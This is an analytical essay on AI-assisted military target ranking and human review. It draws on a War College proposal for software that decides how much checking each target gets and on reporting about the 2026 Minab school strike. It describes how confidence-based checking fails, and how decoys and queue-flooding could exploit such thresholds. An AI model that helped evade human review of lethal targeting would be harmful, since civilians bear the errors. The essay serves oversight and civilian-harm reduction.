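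A headquarters can also let the software rank the targets unless someone objects. The list might take effect at 18:00 each day if nobody has changed it by then. An officer who is asleep or in a briefing just before the deadline would approve the list without reading it. This arrangement suits frequent, minor updates, such as moving a target down the list because of cloud. People tend to notice failures late, when a planner or an aircrew asks why a target is on the tasking order and nobody remembers agreeing to it.

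Finally, the software can pass items to the next stage, or drop them, without showing them to anyone. The people who set its thresholds have made the decision, perhaps months earlier and in another country. Only this arrangement keeps up when there are far more detections than staff, and it is fairly harmless for jobs such as merging duplicate nominations. But an item passed on in error may go unnoticed until a strike goes wrong, and a dropped item leaves no trace unless the software logs it.

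One product can combine several degrees of delegation. Suppose a program reduces 5,000 detections to 86 and recommends an order of priority for them. Its supplier can truthfully call it a recommendation tool, even though nobody saw the other 4,914. The degree of delegation can also change without anyone deciding that it should. If officers have accepted every recommendation for a month, the software is in practice setting the priorities.

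### How long each reviewer has

Consider a headquarters with 20 reviewers who each work ten hours a day. Between them they have 12,000 minutes.

| Targets a day | Minutes for each target |
|---|---|
| 100 | 120 |
| 1,000 | 12 |
| 5,000 | 2.4 |

In two hours, an officer can read the target folder, compare old and new photographs, ask an analyst about the building's function and look for civilians nearby. Twelve minutes is enough to check the main facts in the folder. In 2.4 minutes, the officer can confirm that the picture matches the label, but is unlikely to find out if the label is wrong. These are best-case times, because they assume that one person reviews each target and that nobody spends time on handovers or meetings.

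Missed errors can increase by a larger factor than review time falls. Suppose 2 percent of the proposed targets are wrong, and reviewers catch 90 percent of the errors when they have 12 minutes per target but only 30 percent when they have 2.4. At 1,000 targets a day, 20 are wrong and two get through. At 5,000, 100 are wrong and 70 get through, so five times as many targets produce 35 times as many missed errors. The catch rates are invented, but a headquarters could measure its own by planting errors in exercises.

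A human makes the final decision in all of these cases. An assurance that a human decides establishes who is answerable for a strike, but not whether that person could have found a mistake. To judge that, a legislator or commander would need to know how many minutes reviewers spent on each target, what evidence they opened and how often they refused. The headquarters would need 100 reviewers instead of 20 to spend 12 minutes on each of 5,000 targets.

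The calculation does not show how long anyone spent on the 1,000 targets that American forces struck in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign, since staff may have prepared many of them long before. However careful that work was, what is in a building can change over the years, so the time spent checking old work shortly before the strike matters most.

### Checking some targets more than others

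Reviewers can spend more time on some targets than on others. If they spent one minute on each of 4,500 routine targets, they would have 15 minutes for each of the other 500, but it is difficult to choose which 500 should get the extra time.

In *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, from the US Army War College, Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff propose letting a program decide how much human checking each target gets. They worry about the queue that forms when software finds targets in seconds and analysts have to re-inspect every one. Their program, a fuzzy logic controller, bases its decision on the software's confidence in its identification and the commander's tolerance of risk, which the commander sets with something like a volume knob.

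The controller picks one of three levels of human control. At the maximum, a person verifies the software's output at every stage, from detection to the choice of weapon. At the minimum, software does everything up to the last step. The moderate level is similar to the minimum, except that a person must step in if the software's confidence falls below a strict threshold or its estimate of the risk to civilians and friendly forces exceeds one. At all three levels, only a person can validate the target and authorise the attack.

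In the War College example, risk tolerance and confidence are each rated from 0 to 100. A risk tolerance of 33 counts as half "low" and half "moderate", and a confidence of 66 counts as half "moderate" and half "high". That makes four combinations, each with a weight of 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. The programmer has given each combination a score for human involvement, from 0 (minimum) to 1 (maximum). If the four scores were 0.5, 0, 1 and 0.5, their weighted average would be 0.5. The controller sets minimum checking below 0.25 and maximum checking above 0.75, so this target would get moderate checking.

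If the commander then turned the knob all the way up, the same target could drop to minimum checking, although nobody had learned anything new about it. This is deliberate, as Lowrance and colleagues expect a commander to accept more risk when the enemy is about to overrun friendly troops in open country, and less in a town full of civilians. But they expect the setting to stay the same for some time, and one setting may cover both an empty field and the village beside it. They suggest that the controller could also use the likely harm to civilians as an input, which would help.

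Minimum checking also makes the officer who gives final approval the only person who examines the target. To keep this step from becoming the new bottleneck, several officers could approve attacks under the proposal, and busy headquarters could pass targets to quieter ones. Each target would get more time only if this added reviewers faster than the software added targets.

### When confidence misleads

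A program's confidence figures are least reliable in the cases that most need checking. Lowrance and colleagues acknowledge that a classifier trained on summer photographs of exposed vehicles is likely to make mistakes when classifying half-hidden ones in winter. It may not report low confidence when this happens, as the Air Force found with its overconfident target-recognition program. A controller that relied on such a program's figures would remove the human checks just when the program had started to fail.

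Suppose a program labels 1,000 objects. On the 900 it has seen before in similar conditions, it is 95 percent confident and right 95 percent of the time. On the 100 unfamiliar ones, it is 90 percent confident but right only 25 percent of the time. If staff skip the check whenever confidence is above 85 percent, 120 errors go forward, 75 of them from the unfamiliar objects.

The staff could catch more of these errors by using other criteria to choose what to check, such as the age of the record, a new sensor or season, or a school nearby. They should also check some objects at random, however confident the program is. With 50 random checks a day, they would find about 42 errors in a week, compared with the 19 they would expect from the program's confidence figures, and that difference is large enough to show that something is wrong. Lowrance and colleagues propose spot checks of the raw images,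 but mainly to find targets that the software has missed.

They had not tested the controller, and they suggest that a later version could use how often people correct it to learn how much checking to request. This would work badly in an overloaded headquarters, because reviewers with 2.4 minutes per target would correct very little and the program would learn to request less checking.

Another difficulty is that a target's rank comes without a probability that it is correct. Varying the weights shows how stable a target's rank is, but a building that the database wrongly lists as a headquarters might stay near the top under every set of weights.

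### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli campaign against Iran, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, according to CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen). The number of munitions and a complete list of the dead were among the details still missing, according to an Associated Press account in Iron Mountain Daily News (2026).

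The evidence that American forces hit the school is strong. The Associated Press reported in a reconstruction that at least one US missile struck it (carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Cohen's sources said that within a week, the first two stages of the military's own damage assessment had pointed to the United States. Admiral Cooper later testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack (Bloomberg, cited in The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, 2026). The government has not formally accepted responsibility. President Trump told reporters, "I don't think it was us", but in another interview accepted that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible.

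The school building had once been part of the military compound next door. Satellite images show that it had separate entrances by early 2016, and a play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017, according to a Washington Post analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer. US databases still listed the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that some American analysts had noticed the changes but that the main targeting database did not include them. Senator Tim Kaine (2026) wrote to the defence secretary that the school "continued to be revalidated" as a military target, and cited reports that one analyst had raised concerns as early as 2019.

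The database apparently displayed automatic warnings that intelligence was out of date, and a target could join a strike list only with a senior officer's approval, according to a summary of CNN's reporting by Harici, a Turkish news site. Cohen's sources said that senior commanders bypassed such warnings and approved the strikes. Two of the sources said the reason was "expediency" in the rush to supply targets at the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school. The sources are anonymous, and the Pentagon has not published anything that confirms or refutes their account.

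A preliminary military inquiry found the United States at fault for a strike on a school in Iran, according to a New York Times article carried by the Oman Observer (*U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*). A formal investigation followed in March under an officer from outside Central Command. Such investigations usually include sworn statements or interviews and can lead to disciplinary action (Reuters, in Al-Monitor, 2026). Members of Congress say the officer submitted a first version in April. On 26 November, O'Connor reported that the Pentagon had still not released the findings.

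The military had also not ordered, by early July, the review that normally follows a notable strike, in which analysts, typically from the Defense Intelligence Agency, examine all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. A US official told CNN that the formal investigation was meant to replace this review, and that the delay came from the need to examine failures going back years and several layers of possible missteps. Other sources said that Central Command had restricted the investigators' findings to a handful of officers. If so, commanders still choosing targets in Iran could not use those findings to avoid a similar mistake.

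Accounts conflict on what part the software played. In March, officials told the New York Times that investigators had considered whether AI was to blame, but that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and human error was more likely. In September, according to Chennamkulath, officials familiar with the investigation described a chain of failures that included heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems, outdated intelligence, a wrong classification and compressed timelines. The later account may reflect a fuller inquiry, but it is second-hand and does not specify what any program did with the school's record.

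The wrong classification was years old, so software used in the 2026 campaign probably did not create it. Public evidence does not show whether a program ranked the school or how high, whether the warnings appeared on the screen where commanders approved targets, or how long anyone looked at it. Defense One argues that Maven let targets move through the process faster than people could validate them. This is plausible, but it is an inference from the fact that the error got through, and the same error could have survived a slow review by people who trusted the database.

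### The September hearing and the Pentagon's position

Members of Congress had been asking about the software since March. In a letter reported by Common Dreams, a group of Democrats asked whether the military had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target, and whether a human had then verified it. Kaine's questions in July were mostly about procedure, such as how an analyst reports a concern about a target and what happens next. His questions may be more useful, because an ignored concern could lead to the same strike with or without AI.

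Witnesses told Congress on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The review-time calculation supports the warning arithmetically. Whether American staffs had reached the point where approval no longer ensured control depends on how many reviewers they had and how long each review took, and the Pentagon has published neither figure.

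The Pentagon says that commanders decide on every strike and that Maven does not independently select or remove targets. In testimony to the House in May, Stanley (2026), the department's AI chief, described tools that "amplify human judgment" and reported four times as many users and an eightfold rise in daily AI data consumption. Those figures don't show how well anyone checked the results. *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (Lee, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth named "targeting cycles" among the areas where AI gives the military an advantage.

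Congress has had trouble verifying the Pentagon's assurance. Asked whether a person is always involved in approving strikes, House Armed Services Committee chair Mike Rogers replied, "I don't have that kind of fidelity into it," according to NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used*. The rule that people select targets is also partly department policy, and Small Wars Journal (2026) quotes a warning that the executive branch can reinterpret, waive or quietly revise Pentagon directives without Congress.

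Central Command, the Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes after the strike, according to The Yeshiva World, which again drew on Bloomberg. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Staff also have stronger procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike. The changes do not prove that Maven caused the error, since the military could sensibly add a safeguard to software that was not at fault.

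Maven still cannot correct the official databases. If it flags a school that the database lists as a barracks, somebody has to change the record, or the same entry may return in the next plan. Staff may also treat the absence of a flag as evidence that a target has been checked. A program that looks for inconsistencies adds protection if analysts keep looking for them too, but if they stop, they have delegated that work to the program as well.

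### Risks peculiar to delegated priorities

A ranked list always has a top entry, even when nothing on it is worth attacking. If the program rescales its scores each day so that the best remaining target gets 1, the 5,000th target can look as important as the first did. A headquarters can then keep working down the list and report the number of strikes as progress.

Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders in the Iran war had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". By July, Admiral Cooper had reportedly told the White House that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, yet in November Iran was still attacking American forces and the few tankers using the Strait of Hormuz. The software did not necessarily cause the shortage of targets, since American commanders also ran short in Korea and Afghanistan, but faster targeting gets a force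 to the end of its list sooner. The staff could set a minimum value that a target must have to justify a strike, and report progress toward the objective itself, such as how many days the port has stayed open.

Weights that no longer match the commander's intent do more damage as delegation increases. An officer reviewing a recommended order of targets may notice that it still favours a port the reinforcements no longer need, but if the order takes effect automatically, nobody may check it. The staff can make every set of weights expire on a given date or at an event such as the landing. After that, the program can still recommend an order, but it should not put one into effect until the commander has confirmed the weights.

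**Enemy manipulation of the target list.** Decoys can waste missions under any system, but a rule that reduces checking for confident identifications gives the enemy a reason to build more convincing decoys. A close copy of a missile launcher would be identified with high confidence and therefore get the least human attention. The enemy can also fill the queue with doubtful objects. Reviewing 400 of them at 12 minutes each would take 4,800 minutes, or 40 percent of the reviewers' day. Commanders should keep the thresholds secret and change them from time to time.

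**Neglect of low-ranked targets.** If the 20 reviewers spend 30 minutes on each target, they can cover 400 a day. If the list has 5,000 entries, nobody looks at the other 4,600. Sensors also tend to be assigned to high-ranked targets, so the records at the bottom grow older while those at the top improve. When the staff have dealt with the top of the list, the program promotes targets whose records nobody has opened for weeks.

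Checking a small random sample of the low-ranked entries each day would help. If 1 percent of them have a serious error, a daily check of 20 has an 18 percent chance of finding at least one. Over ten days, the chance rises to 87 percent.

**Blurred responsibility.** An analyst may assume that the software will flag an old record. The software's designers may assume that the database is accurate, and the officer who approves the list may assume that the analyst and the designers have both done their work. Each can truthfully say they relied on someone else. The official who described several layers of failure at Minab may have meant something similar, though only the unpublished report could confirm it. A headquarters can reduce the problem by making one named officer responsible for the weights, one for the exclusions and one for any rule that lets a target skip a check. The officer who approves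 a target should also be able to see which checks it skipped.

**Escalation.** Suppose a radar guides the enemy's air defences and also warns its government of missile attacks on the capital. A program that scores targets by how much destroying them would help the air campaign would rank the radar highly. But destroying it might convince the enemy government that a much larger attack was coming. The air component's criteria would not cover this danger, because political leaders decide whether to risk a wider war.

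Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, describes how British targeting doctrine has a legal adviser judge whether the force could lawfully strike a target and a policy adviser judge whether it should. A lawful strike can still split a coalition or anger a country whose help will be needed for a settlement. No fixed rule can settle the policy question, so the staff should set limits that send targets that carry these risks to a person, and leave that person enough time to consult a government.

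### The case for delegating more

Human review takes time, and its defenders sometimes overlook the harm that delay can cause. Lowrance and colleagues point out that in recent counterinsurgency campaigns, American forces faced a few targets at a time and could spend weeks on each. In a war against a large army, thousands of vehicles might threaten friendly troops at once, and many would have moved since the last plan was made.

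If sensors find 1,000 rocket launchers at once, 20 reviewers who spend 12 minutes on each can review 100 an hour, so the last launcher waits ten hours. If every launcher can fire within the hour, the reviewers reach only the first 100 in time, and those should be the most dangerous. Letting software sort the queue could save many friendly lives, and even a mediocre ranking would probably do better than order of arrival. Reviewers would still spend the full 12 minutes on each launcher before anyone attacked it.

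Software is also consistent. A formula applies the same weights at any hour, whichever service nominated the target. People are much less predictable, as the company commanders who matched their superior's intent in only about half of their decisions showed. But a formula also repeats its mistakes, so one wrong weight affects every target on every list, while a tired officer's errors affect only part of a shift. Once somebody finds the wrong weight, though, a single correction fixes all of the lists.

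Tired and frightened people make terrible errors even when no AI is involved. O'Connor notes that investigators blamed the 1988 shooting down of the Iranian airliner on overwhelmed personnel aboard USS Vincennes. If CNN's sources are right about Minab, the automatic warnings worked there and senior people bypassed them. On that account, the military had delegated too little to the software, because it could display a warning but could not hold the target back.

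Larry Lewis, who has advised the Pentagon and the State Department on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", not whether a human or a machine decides. In his experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and software that copies the existing process can make the same errors faster. He added that armed forces rarely ask suppliers for features that prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them. Summers similarly wants allied governments to redesign oversight for faster systems, and to agree beforehand which judgements must stay with people.

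Commanders could begin by giving a program more power to stop an attack than to start one. The program could hold any target with an old record, a civilian feature in a recent photograph or an unresolved objection from an analyst without asking permission, but it would need a person's agreement to release the target or add a new one. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 targets planned for the first day of a war have old records. Rechecking them at 12 minutes each would take 2,400 minutes, a fifth of the reviewers' day, plus whatever time it takes to get new photographs.

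People can also die because of a hold, if the target is a launcher about to fire on friendly troops. Commanders therefore need a way to override holds, but they should have to do it one target at a time, with a name and a reason for each, because overriding the whole list would release the school for attack along with the launcher.
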